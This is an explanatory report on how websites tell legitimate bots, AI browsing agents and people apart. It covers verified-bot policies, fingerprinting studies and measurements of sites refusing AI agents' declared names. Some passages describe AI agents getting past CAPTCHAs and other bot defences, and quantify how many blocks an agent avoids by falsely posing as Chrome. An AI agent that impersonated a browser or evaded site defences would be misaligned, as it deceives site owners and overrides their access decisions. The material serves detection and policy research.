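# Legitimate and malicious bots as a model for judging AI agents

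## What makes a bot good or bad?

A bot is a program that sends requests to websites without a person making each one. Google runs one to find pages for its search engine. Online shops use them to check every few minutes that their checkout still works, and thieves use them to test millions of stolen passwords. Site owners have had to tell welcome bots from unwelcome ones almost since the web began. In practice, they judge a bot by what it is for (intent), whether it identifies itself truthfully (disclosure) and what it does on the site (behaviour).

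They formed that habit around fairly simple programs. An AI agent, a system built on a language model that receives a goal and chooses its own steps, fits it less easily. Someone who wants a cheap flight can now have an agent open an airline's site, fill in the form and pay, and the airline has to decide what kind of visitor that was. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes AI agents as the fastest-growing part of the automated traffic on its network. Cloudflare is a content delivery network (CDN), a company that carries other sites' traffic and often filters their bots.

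### What a site owner can see

A bot's request to a web server looks much like one from a person's browser. Both are a few lines of text that ask for a page. One line gives the page's address, and another, the User-Agent string, gives the program's name. The server can also log the network address (IP address) the request came from and when it arrived. The User-Agent string and IP address are weaker evidence of who sent the request than they seem. Any program can copy the User-Agent string because it is free text, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, and cloud providers share IP addresses between customers and reassign them over time.

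A server log doesn't record why a visitor requested a page. A search engine, a competitor collecting prices and a customer may all request the same product page. The site owner can learn what each wanted only from what happens next, and may never find out.

Yet site owners care about a bot's purpose. A crawler, which visits many pages to build an index or an archive, uses bandwidth, but a search engine's crawler also brings the site readers. An uptime monitor, which requests a page at intervals to check that the site still answers, often works for the site owner directly. Malicious bots try stolen passwords on login pages (credential stuffing), buy up scarce goods for resale (scalping) or send so many requests that the site stops answering anyone. A good deal of other bot traffic breaks nothing, but many site owners still do not want it. The *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, which owns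 the bot-defence firm Imperva, found that rules customers had written themselves blocked 11.9% of AI crawlers.

Bots' share of web traffic depends on which requests are counted. In June 2026, bots made 57.2% of requests for HTML content (the web pages themselves), according to Cloudflare data reported in Hello Partner's *bots have now surpassed human traffic online says cloudflare ceo* (2026). From July to September 2026, they made 35.5% of all requests, including those for images and scripts, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to Cloudflare data reported in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The gap probably arises because a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while many crawlers fetch only the text.

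Thales estimates that bots made up 53% of traffic in 2025, but it measures sites that pay for protection, where bots concentrate. It classes 40% of all traffic as bad bots and 13% as good ones, so about three in four bots are bad by its count. These figures depend on classification rules, which can change. On 24 September 2026, the bot share in Cloudflare's data jumped by about two percentage points in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, since bot activity in three unrelated countries is unlikely to shift on the same day.

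### Intent, disclosure and behaviour in four bots

Two familiar bots illustrate the criteria. A card tester runs stolen card numbers through a shop's payment page to learn which ones still work. A ticket hoarder grabs seats the moment a sale opens.

| Bot | Intent | Disclosure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Build an index that leads people to the site | Fixed name, published IP addresses | Reads many public pages at a moderate rate and keeps out of areas the owner has closed |
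| Uptime monitor | Learn whether the site is working | Fixed name, published IP addresses | Requests the same page every few minutes |
| Card tester | Find out which stolen cards are usable | Poses as a shopper's browser | Makes many small payment attempts, most of which fail |
| Ticket hoarder | Take tickets before people can, usually to resell them | Poses as many separate shoppers | Completes checkouts within seconds, over and over, from many addresses |

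The criteria agree for these four bots, so a site owner could judge them by any one criterion. For other bots, the criteria can conflict. A security tester hired by the site owner probes for the same weak spots as an attacker, so their behaviour looks alike and only the purpose and permission differ. A competitor's price scraper may give its true name and read slowly but still be unwelcome. A student's unnamed script that fetches ten pages harms nobody. Names can also be false. *Cloudflare* (Manic, 2026), a column on machine traffic, reports that the largest "AI crawler" in the author's own data was a program scanning for credentials under a nonprofit's name.

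A single request seldom reveals whether a bot's behaviour is malicious. Several thousand payment attempts with wrong card numbers in an hour are card testing, but one such attempt looks like a typing error. According to Thales, the most damaging bot attacks of 2025 used login, search, booking and checkout pages as designed, without exploiting any software flaw, through "valid requests executed at invalid scale or frequency". A site owner therefore judges a pattern of requests, which takes time to build up.

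A bot is called bad because of its intent, but intent is the only one of the three criteria that leaves no direct trace on the server. In practice, judging a bot depends mostly on disclosure and behaviour, which matter partly in themselves and partly as proxies for intent.

### From robots.txt to lists of verified bots

All three ideas appear in the web's first years. In *WWW robots should be identified*, from July 1993, Putz asked anyone running a robot to publish its IP address. Putz wanted to separate robots from readers when compiling statistics from the server's logs. In guidelines from the same year, preserved on The Web Robots Pages, Martijn Koster asked robot writers to consider whether their purpose was "really worth it", to put the robot's name in the User-agent field so that people could get in touch when something went wrong, and to go only a few levels deep into a site.

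Crawlers had been overwhelming the site Koster ran, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). His remedy was robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the server. In it, the site owner lists the parts of the site that a named bot, or all bots, should leave alone. A well-made crawler fetches this file first and skips the listed parts. When Koster (1994) announced the method in *ANNOUNCE*, his examples of what to list were large archives, temporary information and scripts that generate endless addresses, all places where a crawler wastes its own time as well as the server's. Most robots then in operation already followed the file, or the people behind them had promised they would.

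Compliance with robots.txt was voluntary from the start. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) presents the file as a consensus among robot authors on a mailing list, "not enforced by anybody". It remained an informal standard until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which issues the internet's technical standards, published a formal version. That version, *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), still describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and warns that they are not a form of access authorization. Robots.txt therefore sorts bots only by whether they keep out of closed areas, and it restrains only those whose operators (the companies or people that run them) choose to consult it.

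For the rest, defenders needed a description of abuse. In 2015 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, began a catalogue of automated threats that now has 21 entries. It lists card testing as carding. The ticket-hoarding bot falls under scalping if it buys tickets, and under denial of inventory if it only holds them in baskets so that nobody else can buy them. The entries describe what a bot does to a site, which gave vendors common terms for counting attacks. In 2025 these threats made up 21% of all the attacks that Thales recorded and stopped.

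A list of abuses does not help a site owner who wants to allow Googlebot but block its imitators. CDNs were well placed to solve this problem because they handle traffic for many sites and can check a bot once for all of them. They introduced the category of "verified bots", whose claimed identity a CDN has checked and whose conduct meets that CDN's rules.

Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy*, as it stood in April 2024, required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, carry a name that no other verified service used, and have public documentation of its name format or expected behaviour. An operator that proved the bot's identity with a list of IP addresses had to be the only user of those addresses. The bot's purpose also had to be "benign or helpful" to site owners and to the users of the service, which ruled out scalpers, credential stuffing and excessive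 scraping. One example the policy gave of an invalid use was a shop scraping its direct competitors' prices.

### Cloudflare's definition of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare replaced this scheme. The change matters widely because more than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare's network, according to Lee and Becker in *Your site, your rules*. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* now defines a verified bot as a bot or agent that is "transparent about who it is and what it does", and divides this definition into two requirements.

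A good bot must first identify itself honestly. Its operator has to make it recognisable by a method that gives a definite answer. The operator can sign each request with a cryptographic key under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, publish a list of the bot's IP addresses together with a stable User-Agent string, or rely on reverse DNS, a lookup that shows which domain name belongs to an address.

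The other requirement is non-abusive behaviour. The bot must obey robots.txt and similar crawl directives and keep its request rate reasonable, and Cloudflare must not have seen it evading site owners' preferences or attacking sites. Because of that last condition, the status depends on what Cloudflare has noticed so far. Cloudflare's network is large enough to make this useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the bot always behaves well.

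Separately, Cloudflare sorts every bot it tracks into one or more of eleven classes of behaviour:

| Class | What the bot does |
|---|---|
| Search | Crawls sites to build search indexes or databases from which AI systems retrieve text |
| Agent | Visits a page on behalf of a person who directs it |
| Training | Collects content to train or fine-tune AI models |
| Transact | Checks out or carries out other transactions for users |
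| Data Collection | Scrapes prices, gathers competitive intelligence, supplies third-party analytics |
| Security Testing | Scans for vulnerabilities and runs penetration tests |
| SEO | Audits sites for search ranking and accessibility |
| Ads Verification | Checks where ads appear and looks for ad fraud |
| Social / Link Preview | Fetches previews of links for social platforms and messaging apps |
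| Feed Fetching | Collects news feeds and podcasts |
| Monitoring & Operations | Checks uptime and health, delivers automatic messages between applications |

A bot is also labeled "direct" if only its operator can send requests through it, or "intermediary" if a wide range of other people can too.

Cloudflare lists six examples of breaches that get a service removed from the global allowlist, all carried over from the older policy. Three occur when the operator registers IP addresses that other services also use, adds a block of addresses it didn't mention at registration, or loses control of its addresses to an attacker. Two others are leaving known vulnerabilities unpatched and running an AI crawler that ignores the crawl-delay line in robots.txt, which sets a minimum pause between requests. The sixth is that "the disclosed purpose of the service does not reflect on the traffic". Lee and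 Becker add a rule that a bot that reproduces pages in full cannot currently have verified status.

Neither bar includes the old requirement of a benign purpose. Cloudflare now asks what a bot's purpose is and whether the operator has been truthful about it, rather than whether the purpose is good. Price scraping, the 2024 policy's example of an invalid use, is now listed in the table under Data Collection. A price scraper must still clear both bars before Cloudflare verifies it, and the site owner then decides whether to let its class in. The table also has no row for wrongdoing, so a ticket hoarder judged by its acts alone is a Transact bot. Its disguise and its rate of buying would keep it off the list.

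### How little of this measures intent

The new scheme relies on operators to declare a bot's intent. According to PPC Land, operators submitting a bot to Cloudflare since August 2026 state what it does, what they keep and republish, and who runs it. An automated review then tests whether the bot duplicates an existing entry, whether its User-Agent pattern is specific enough, and whether its proof of identity holds, for instance by fetching the list of IP addresses. Cloudflare built the review because annual submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023, too many for its staff to judge each one by hand. These checks all concern identity, and none can establish what the bot is for.

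A bot's traffic can show that it isn't doing what its operator declared. If a self-described uptime monitor starts downloading the whole product catalogue, its operator has to explain the breach. Cloudflare reserves the right to move a bot to another category when its public documentation and observed behaviour differ from the operator's submission. But a site can't detect a purpose that doesn't change how the bot behaves there. A bot copying pages for a search index can make the same requests as one copying them to train a model, and only the operator knows how the pages were used.

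Cloudflare's statistics show how easily the labels can change. In the autumn of 2026, the company reclassified the purposes of past AI crawling, which changed the purpose assigned to about 8% of August's crawling. The share attributed to training rose from 40.15% to 48.25%, and the share attributed to search fell from 16.45% to 8.35%. TechnologyChecker, which compared the old and new figures, says that only the labels changed, not the crawling.

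### Four kinds of AI visitor

The term "AI bot" is too coarse for the bots that AI companies send. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) distinguish four kinds in *FP-Agent*.

A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collects text to train language models. A search crawler, such as Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, builds an index that an AI system can consult later, much like a conventional search engine's index. An on-demand fetcher, such as Perplexity-User, opens a page when a user asks something. A browsing agent clicks and types in a web browser, and sometimes buys things. It may run on a company's servers or, like Claude for Chrome, on the user's computer.

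The browsing agent differs from the others because a language model chooses its actions one at a time, with no sequence written beforehand. At each step, the software sends the model the page's underlying code, an annotated screenshot or both. The model returns an instruction, such as a click or some text to type, the software carries it out in the browser, and the cycle repeats with the resulting page. A crawler's route also depends on the links it finds, but its operator has fixed what it does at every page.

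Thales attributes 85% of detectable AI traffic in 2025 to crawlers and 15% to fetchers, but warns that a much larger part of AI-driven automation goes unverified. Sources define these categories differently. Thales counts training and search crawlers together, while Cloudflare separates them and puts on-demand fetchers and browsing agents together in its Agent class. A fetcher that reads one page and an agent that fills in a form can therefore carry the same label, although an agent that goes on to pay may also count under Transact. Cloudflare planned to block the Agent class by default on pages with ads for new customers from September 2026.

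A bot that identifies itself honestly can still behave in ways that a bot filter rejects. Thales found that, among the AI clients it could detect, 10.8% of fetcher sessions and 8.8% of crawler sessions triggered its rules for bad bots. These percentages don't show how many of the sessions were abusive and how many only looked abusive. Thales has begun to treat AI agents as a third category, alongside good bots and bad bots.

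The older scheme depends on each bot having one operator, one fixed purpose and one repeated behaviour. The 2024 conditions make sense for such a bot, which has a name of its own and documented behaviour. A search crawler fits this description, and a card tester roughly does too, so a site owner who has recognised either one once can keep treating it the same way. Some large crawlers already had more than one purpose. Lee and Becker name Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as crawlers that combine search with training, and urge companies to run a separate crawler for each use.

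All three parts of the assumption hold less well for a browsing agent. The operator supplies the software, but the end user sets its purpose, which may change with every task. The same program under the same name can compare kettles for one person and buy forty concert tickets for another. In 1994, when most web agents were crawlers, David Eichmann argued in *Ethical Web agents* that the ethical concerns differ between agents that help to create a service and agents that act on behalf of a specific individual. The lists of verified bots developed around agents that create a service.

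## How do websites tell bots, AI agents and people apart?

A list of verified bots helps only with visitors that give their own name. Wang and colleagues point out that many browsing agents use an ordinary Chromium-based browser, so their User-Agent string looks like that of a person using Chrome. A site owner has to recognise these agents from other evidence.

A ticket seller might receive a request for a concert page, labelled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. The sender could be a fan, an AI agent the fan has told to buy two seats, or a ticket hoarder's bot. A bot-management system, often run by a content delivery network (CDN), runs a series of checks on the request. Vendors order these differently, but checks that take little computing tend to come first, and people notice few of them.

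### From a claimed name to a score

The system starts with the name the request gives. If the request had carried the name Googlebot, the ticket seller could have verified it. Google tells site owners to run a reverse DNS lookup on the request's IP address and check that the resulting name belongs to googlebot.com, google.com or googleusercontent.com. They should then look up that name and check that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is needed because whoever controls an IP address can make the first lookup return any name, but only Google can set which addresses a googlebot.com name leads to.

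Bots often impersonate legitimate crawlers. *Is that request really Googlebot?*, a page by the vendor Centinel Analytica, reports that on the median site it covers, one in seven requests under Googlebot's name did not come from Google. Akamai, another large CDN, calls detecting good bots "a game of guesswork" and advises using at least two identifying factors. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake, but it helps identify only bots whose operators choose to sign their requests.

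Nobody publishes a list of addresses for "Chrome on a Mac", so the system can only check what kind of address the request came from. Reputation services label addresses as belonging to data centres, for example, and record past abuse. Few people browse from a data centre, so a visitor that claims to be a laptop but has a data centre's address is suspicious. But one address can serve many people. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of an address used by a VPN, a service that passes on many customers' traffic. A site that allows each client ten requests a second might allow that address a hundred.

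Websites can also get clues about a visitor's software from how it opens a connection. Before any page is sent, the browser and server use a protocol called TLS to agree on how to encrypt their traffic. The browser's first message lists the encryption methods it supports, and the list's content and order depend on the software. A widely used tool called JA4 condenses the message into a short code. If that code matches a scripting library but the User-Agent string is Chrome's, the string is probably false. Websites can make similar comparisons with the other lines of the request. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, contained combinations that no real browser would produce.

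Once the page loads, a script can read details of the browser and the machine, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, reported 13 cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues independently measured the same values in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). This combination is odd for a home computer, so it is a good clue, but it reflects the machines OpenAI was using at the time and would disappear if OpenAI changed them.

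If doubt remains, the system can set a challenge. This may be a visual puzzle (a CAPTCHA), a background script that examines the browser, or a calculation that takes little computing power for one visitor but a lot for a bot that opens thousands of pages. Cloudflare's challenge, Turnstile, runs nearly three billion times a day, according to Elmore and Wolters in *Introducing Precursor*.

Puzzles distinguished people from bots because software could not solve them, but increasingly it can. Fayolle and colleagues tested 12 tools against each of nine sets of defences on test sites. Two AI agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past all nine when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The robots.txt file stopped only Scrapy, a scraping program that follows it by default.

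The system can also track what the visitor does on the page. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, people moved the mouse in continuous curves, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to the spot it clicked. Some agents pasted whole phrases into a form, and others typed with a few thousandths of a second between keys. People typed far more slowly and unevenly, and often pressed the next key before letting go of the last.

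The system then combines these signals into a score. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 to 99, where 1 means Cloudflare is quite certain the request was automated, 2 to 29 means "likely automated" and 30 to 99 means "likely human". Verified bots form a separate group. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, one engine matches each request against known fingerprints, another runs a script in the browser, and an optional one looks for departures from a site's usual traffic. A machine-learning model makes most of the detections. It estimates the probability that the client is human and maps that estimate onto the scale to produce the score.

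This calculation does not estimate harm. Cloudflare's wording can suggest otherwise, because it lists headless browsers (browsers that software controls, with no visible window) among "malicious fingerprints", although many harmless testing and monitoring tools also use them.

Finally, the ticket seller's own rules turn the score into a decision to allow, challenge, slow or block. The seller might let every visitor read the concert page but challenge any score below 30 at checkout. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes further responses that Cloudflare planned for late 2026. One is a queue that slows down legitimate shopping agents without refusing them. Others, for suspected bad bots, include decoy pages and a random mix of blocking, challenging and allowing, which gives the bot's developer less to learn from.

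Pope writes in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* that customers can tolerate an occasional bot, but that wrongly turning away a real visitor hurts them. Cloudflare therefore first runs each new version of its model alongside the old one, without letting it affect visitors. The risk of blocking real visitors also gives site owners reason to set lenient rules that let doubtful visitors through.

### What the fingerprinting studies found

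Fingerprinting means recognising software by its technical and behavioural traces, regardless of how it identifies itself. In 2026, three research teams tested how well this works on AI agents. Each team built its own website, recorded visits from known sources, trained a classifier on some of these visits and tested it on the rest.

Wang and colleagues had seven agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum, with 1,000 runs per agent, and had 56 students do the same tasks. Kang and colleagues sent six agents through seven pages, 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. Fayolle and colleagues collected 1,383 visits from 12 tools, six of them AI agents, and from their own browsing. They left out behaviour because they wanted to know what a site can learn from a single request.

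| Study | Address and connection | Browser details | Behaviour | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (F1) | – | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Kang and colleagues (accuracy) | TLS and related settings 0.767; request headers 0.820; timing 0.857 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | IP address 0.596; TLS 0.454; both 0.806 | 0.931 | – | 0.993 |

Accuracy is the share of visits that the classifier labels correctly. F1 combines what share of an agent's visits the classifier finds with how often it is right when it attributes a visit to that agent. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

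Behaviour was the most accurate signal in every study that measured it. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had such similar connections and headers that the classifier never identified Google's Gemini from either. Mouse and keyboard patterns distinguished all three. The 100% result covers the six agents and the people, but not the crawlers, which ran no scripts and so left no behaviour to classify. The crawlers were easy to identify from their connections.

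The teams got different results from browser details. In Wang and colleagues' data, three agents running on the same Mac produced the same browser fingerprint, and the classifier did no better than chance at telling them apart. Fayolle and colleagues also ran several agents on shared machines but distinguished them much better, probably because they recorded more details, including the request headers and which permissions each browser granted. They also found that "stealth" settings, which are meant to hide automation, often made an agent easier to detect because the altered details contradicted one another.

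Good behavioural evidence takes time to collect. Wang and colleagues' classifier stopped improving after about one minute when it used both browser details and behaviour, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. A forum might be able to wait that long, but a ticket hoarder's bot can finish a checkout within seconds, before the behavioural evidence is complete. Kang and colleagues passed an F1 of 0.6 after three requests, but mostly by using connection and header data.

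Wang and colleagues also tested the same seven agents against a defence that site owners already use, the AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan. The controls fully blocked only one agent, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself by name. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid products, which use more signals.

### From a test site to the open web

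These results show that current agents, in their usual settings, leave enough traces for a classifier to identify them if it has already seen examples of each. This was not certain in advance, since agents use real browsers. The results do not show that a site could sort its everyday traffic with 99% accuracy.

In all three studies, the classifier chose from a fixed list of visitors, but on the open web, agents it was not trained on appear all the time. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They had 14 language models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same harness (the software that connects a model to a browser) and tried to identify each model from its clicks, scrolls and timing. The best-recognised model reached an F1 of 0.96 on one set of tasks, and the weakest result was 0.45. Guessing would give about 0.07.

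They then withheld one model at a time from training and tested whether the classifier could detect that it was unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most models scored somewhat above 0.6. The model that had been easiest to identify when it was included in training scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. Changing the harness reduced performance even more. A classifier trained on one harness fell almost to chance on another, although training on both brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The fingerprint therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, and developers can change either one at any time.

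Results can also depend on the test site. When Wang and colleagues trained on two of their tasks and tested on the third, the F1 score using behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details kept it at 0.93 or above. In Kang and colleagues' test, four of the six agents skipped the last scenario in every run, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened. Its perfect score may therefore partly reflect how the agents handled that particular set of pages.

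The samples of people were small and uniform. Wang and colleagues recruited undergraduates, and Fayolle and colleagues used their own visits from two Linux machines. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use the researchers' laptop, so the connection and header features that marked a visitor as human partly identified that laptop. When the researchers checked for this by removing the features most likely to identify a machine, F1 for recognising people from the connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the combined result stayed perfect. Their study also had only 30 people, and a system that misjudged one person in twenty would still get all 30 right about a fifth of the time.

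Fingerprints also go out of date. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months, and Kang and colleagues did not test whether their classifier still works on later versions. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents come to type and scroll more like people. The seven agents in their study were not actively evading detection, but someone developing an agent to hoard tickets would try to evade it.

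### Agents in the user's own browser

Detection depends heavily on where an agent runs. A cloud agent uses its operator's machines, browser and network, which tend to be the same across customers. Fayolle and colleagues recognised every cloud agent in their study from IP address and TLS alone.

An agent on the end user's computer borrows all of this from the user. Claude for Chrome, for example, is an extension that works inside the person's existing browser. Its requests come from the same home internet address and open the connection exactly as that copy of Chrome always does. It can also use the person's cookies, the small files that let a site remember a returning customer. The ticket seller correctly sees a known account on a known laptop, but the agent is clicking instead of the person.

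Wang and colleagues' Cloudflare test shows that a defence can block some requests and still miss such an agent. Cloudflare stopped some requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but those came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers. The agents on the test computers finished their tasks.

Local agents can still be detected. Fayolle and colleagues separated them from human visits on the same machines, mainly by small differences in how each tool sets up the browser. In Wang and colleagues' data, no agent shared a browser fingerprint with a person, but they warn against reading much into this because the students used their own computers and the agents used the researchers'. If the agents had run in the students' browsers, many of the fingerprints would presumably have matched. Behaviour is often the best remaining evidence for identifying an agent of this kind.

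### Sessions that pass between person and agent

A challenge at the login page tests a visitor at one moment. Cloudflare's Precursor, which began rolling out on 13 July 2026, monitors the whole session. As the visitor's behaviour changes, it can reassess an earlier pass and update the bot score, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026).

Cloudflare adds a small script to the site's pages as they pass through its network. The script records pointer movements, typing rhythm, which part of the page is active and whether the page is visible, and sends this data back at regular intervals. Cloudflare's servers then check the different kinds of data against one another. For example, typing should occur only when a text box is active, and pointer activity should fit how long the page was visible. The data builds up over the session, so a bot can't erase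 it by reloading the page.

Elmore and Wolters argue that a bot can look human for a few seconds much more easily than for a whole visit. They also say that the script records when keys are pressed but not which ones, and that Cloudflare does not tie the results to user accounts or lasting profiles.

A few weeks after the launch, Lee and Elmore reported on one day of use, which covered 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly websites). Suspicious behaviour often began in the middle of a session, so a single check at the start would have missed it. Behaviour also often shifted from human to agent and back. Their example is a shopper who browses a store and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant.

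Lee and Elmore say that handovers happen "often" but don't give the share of sessions. Precursor also infers each handover from behaviour, and nobody tells Cloudflare when one has really happened. A person who lets a password manager fill in a form might briefly look like an agent. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from agents that run in the user's own browser, where the user can hand over a task with a sentence and take it back with a click.

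When a person and an agent share a session, the ticket seller can't correctly give the whole visit one label. The address, connection, browser and account stay the same. If the seller judges by the first few minutes, the agent at the checkout passes as a person. If the seller blocks whatever looks automated at the checkout, it may lose a fan who has spent twenty minutes choosing seats. The three fingerprinting studies are little help with this, because they labeled each visit as either a person or a particular program.

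### What detection leaves out

Websites can detect whether a visit is automated and sometimes which software made it, but not what the visit is for. If the ticket seller correctly identifies Browser Use, it still doesn't know whether a fan or a hoarder started the program, since anyone can download it. Kang and colleagues gave all their agents the same instructions, so their classifier could learn to tell programs apart but not purposes. The same program used for two different purposes would leave the same connection and browser traces both times.

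Malicious and legitimate agents might behave differently. For example, a hoarder's agent may try to buy forty tickets, while a fan's buys two. The seller must still guess the agent's purpose from its behaviour, and the risk of error grows when malicious visits are rare.

Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them, and observes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". It also notes that some people browse in unusual ways, such as a visually impaired person using a screen reader or employees whose company routes their traffic through a proxy. A low bot score, which indicates likely automation, would be wrong for these people.

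A site can get some evidence of a request's purpose from the bot's operator. Google, for example, publishes separate lists of IP addresses for its on-demand fetchers, which generally ignore robots.txt because a person has asked for the page. A site owner who matches a request to one of these lists can tell that someone wanted the page, but the information about who wanted it and why stays with Google and the user.

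Akamai argues that bot management must now detect intent as well as identity. Its example of good intent is an agent that finds a product, puts it in the basket, logs in and pays, while its example of bad intent is one that tries to buy many products during a sale through several accounts. Both examples describe conduct, from which intent has to be inferred. Akamai acknowledges that site owners lack a clear view of the end user's identity and intent, and that some legitimate agents may be classed as "bad" bots because they lack authentication. It proposes that agents send a token with each request, which could state who the user is and how the data will be used, though the site owner would know only as much about the purpose as someone had disclosed.

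## Do AI agents say what they are, and what does honesty cost them?

A site owner who cannot tell what a bot is for can still check whether it gives its real name. Honest identification is half of Cloudflare's definition of a verified bot. The idea is that operators with nothing to hide have no need to disguise their bots, and ticket hoarders and card testers do disguise theirs as shoppers' browsers. But this reasoning fails if sites turn away harmless agents that give their real names, because the operators of those agents then also have a reason to leave the names out.

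### Which agents give a name

AI companies generally name the bots that run on their own servers. OpenAI publishes a separate name and list of IP addresses for its training crawler, its search crawler, a bot that checks advertisers' pages, and its on-demand fetcher, ChatGPT-User. Many browsing agents, however, keep the Chrome name that their browser sends by default. Such an agent can pass for a person without anyone having decided to deceive the site.

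Bots that give a name rarely prove it. According to DataDome's *AI agent identity crisis*, 80% of AI agents identify themselves only by the User-Agent string, with no published address list, reverse DNS or signature to verify the name. DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

A bot's true name also may not show which AI system will use the pages it collects. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique strings on test pages to trace text in chatbots' answers to the visits that had collected it. Microsoft's Copilot got its text through Bingbot and Google's Gemini through Googlebot, but Anthropic's Claude used Bravebot, another company's search crawler. Some other systems collected pages under generic names. A site owner who blocks every known AI name may therefore still find the site's content in a chatbot's answer.

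### What a name costs

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how websites respond when a program changes only its name. They wanted to know whether sites cloak, which means showing different visitors different pages at the same address, when the visitor is an AI agent. The sites mostly refused the agents outright.

The researchers began with the 10,000 most popular domains on a list from October 2026. They dropped the many that returned no ordinary web page to Chrome, along with national duplicates of the same site, leaving 4,705 sites. Their program opened each site's home page and up to two inner pages under Chrome's name and 14 others. It sent every request from the same network and copied Chrome's connection settings, so only the User-Agent string differed.

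Web pages sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the visitor, so the program fetched each page as Chrome three times, at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. The researchers counted a refusal only if all three Chrome fetches succeeded while the other name got an error, a block or challenge page, or no answer within 25 seconds. They also ran the test from a home internet connection, on the home pages of a smaller sample.

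| Name in the request | What it is | Sites refusing it, university network | Sites refusing it, home line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Ordinary browser | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Unknown bot | Invented research bot | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude-User | On-demand fetcher | 17.7% | 13.4% |
| HeadlessChrome | Browser under software control | 18.6% | 14.2% |
| Perplexity-User | On-demand fetcher | 20.3% | 15.2% |
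| ChatGPT-User | On-demand fetcher | 21.2% | 16.0% |
| Googlebot | Search crawler | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| python-requests | Common programming library | 23.1% | 17.6% |
| GPTBot | Training crawler | 26.2% | 21.0% |
| ClaudeBot | Training crawler | 27.8% | 22.7% |

When the researchers repeated the refused requests from the university network four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred, so chance probably explains very few of them.

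Only 5.7% of sites refused the invented bot, even though it identified itself as a bot. About three quarters of ChatGPT-User's refusals therefore came from its particular name. Sites refused the names Googlebot and python-requests about as often as ChatGPT-User, so the extra refusals apply to well-known automated names in general. An unfamiliar bot gets past many of these rules because they don't list its name.

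Site owners did not write most of these rules. Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User and 0.9% refused the invented bot, which suggests that Cloudflare blocks names on a list of AI bots. The figures for sites behind Akamai were 45% and 32%, which looks more like a filter that blocks bots of any kind.

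The refusals also do not match the sites' robots.txt rules. Of the refusals that on-demand fetchers met, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt does not forbid them, and 62% of the sites that forbid a fetcher in robots.txt served it anyway. Even an operator that follows robots.txt exactly therefore cannot predict which sites will let its agent in.

A refusal also hurts the end user, who often doesn't notice. Chen and colleagues had six language models answer questions both from what the agent had received and from what a browser had received. When the agent had received only a block page, the answer based on it differed materially from the browser-based one far more often than two browser-based answers differed from each other. The gap was 83 to 100 percentage points, though the sample included only 38 refused pages.

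A declared name also lets a site show an agent something different from what its user would see. Only 3.2% to 4.6% of sites altered a page for an AI name, but 2.9% did so for the invented bot too. One major news publisher, however, added a bank's sponsored text to its pages for every AI name but not for browsers or Googlebot.

These refusals come mainly from popular sites behind large CDNs. In a sample of 2,047 less popular sites, the refusal rate for on-demand fetchers fell to between 7.8% and 10.9%. Many sites do not filter bots at all. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of 21,491 popular sites let in all ten of DataDome's test bots.

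### The spoofing dividend

An agent that is refused access can try again under a false name. Chen and colleagues define the "spoofing dividend" as the share of refusals under a given name that disappear when the same program identifies itself as Chrome.

Suppose 1,000 sites all serve a person's browser, but 250 of them block a simple program that calls itself ChatGPT-User. When the program tries those 250 sites again, calling itself Chrome, 153 let it in and 97 still block it. The spoofing dividend is 153 divided by 250, or about 61%. The other 97 sites must be blocking the program for some reason other than its name, perhaps because it doesn't run scripts as a real browser would.

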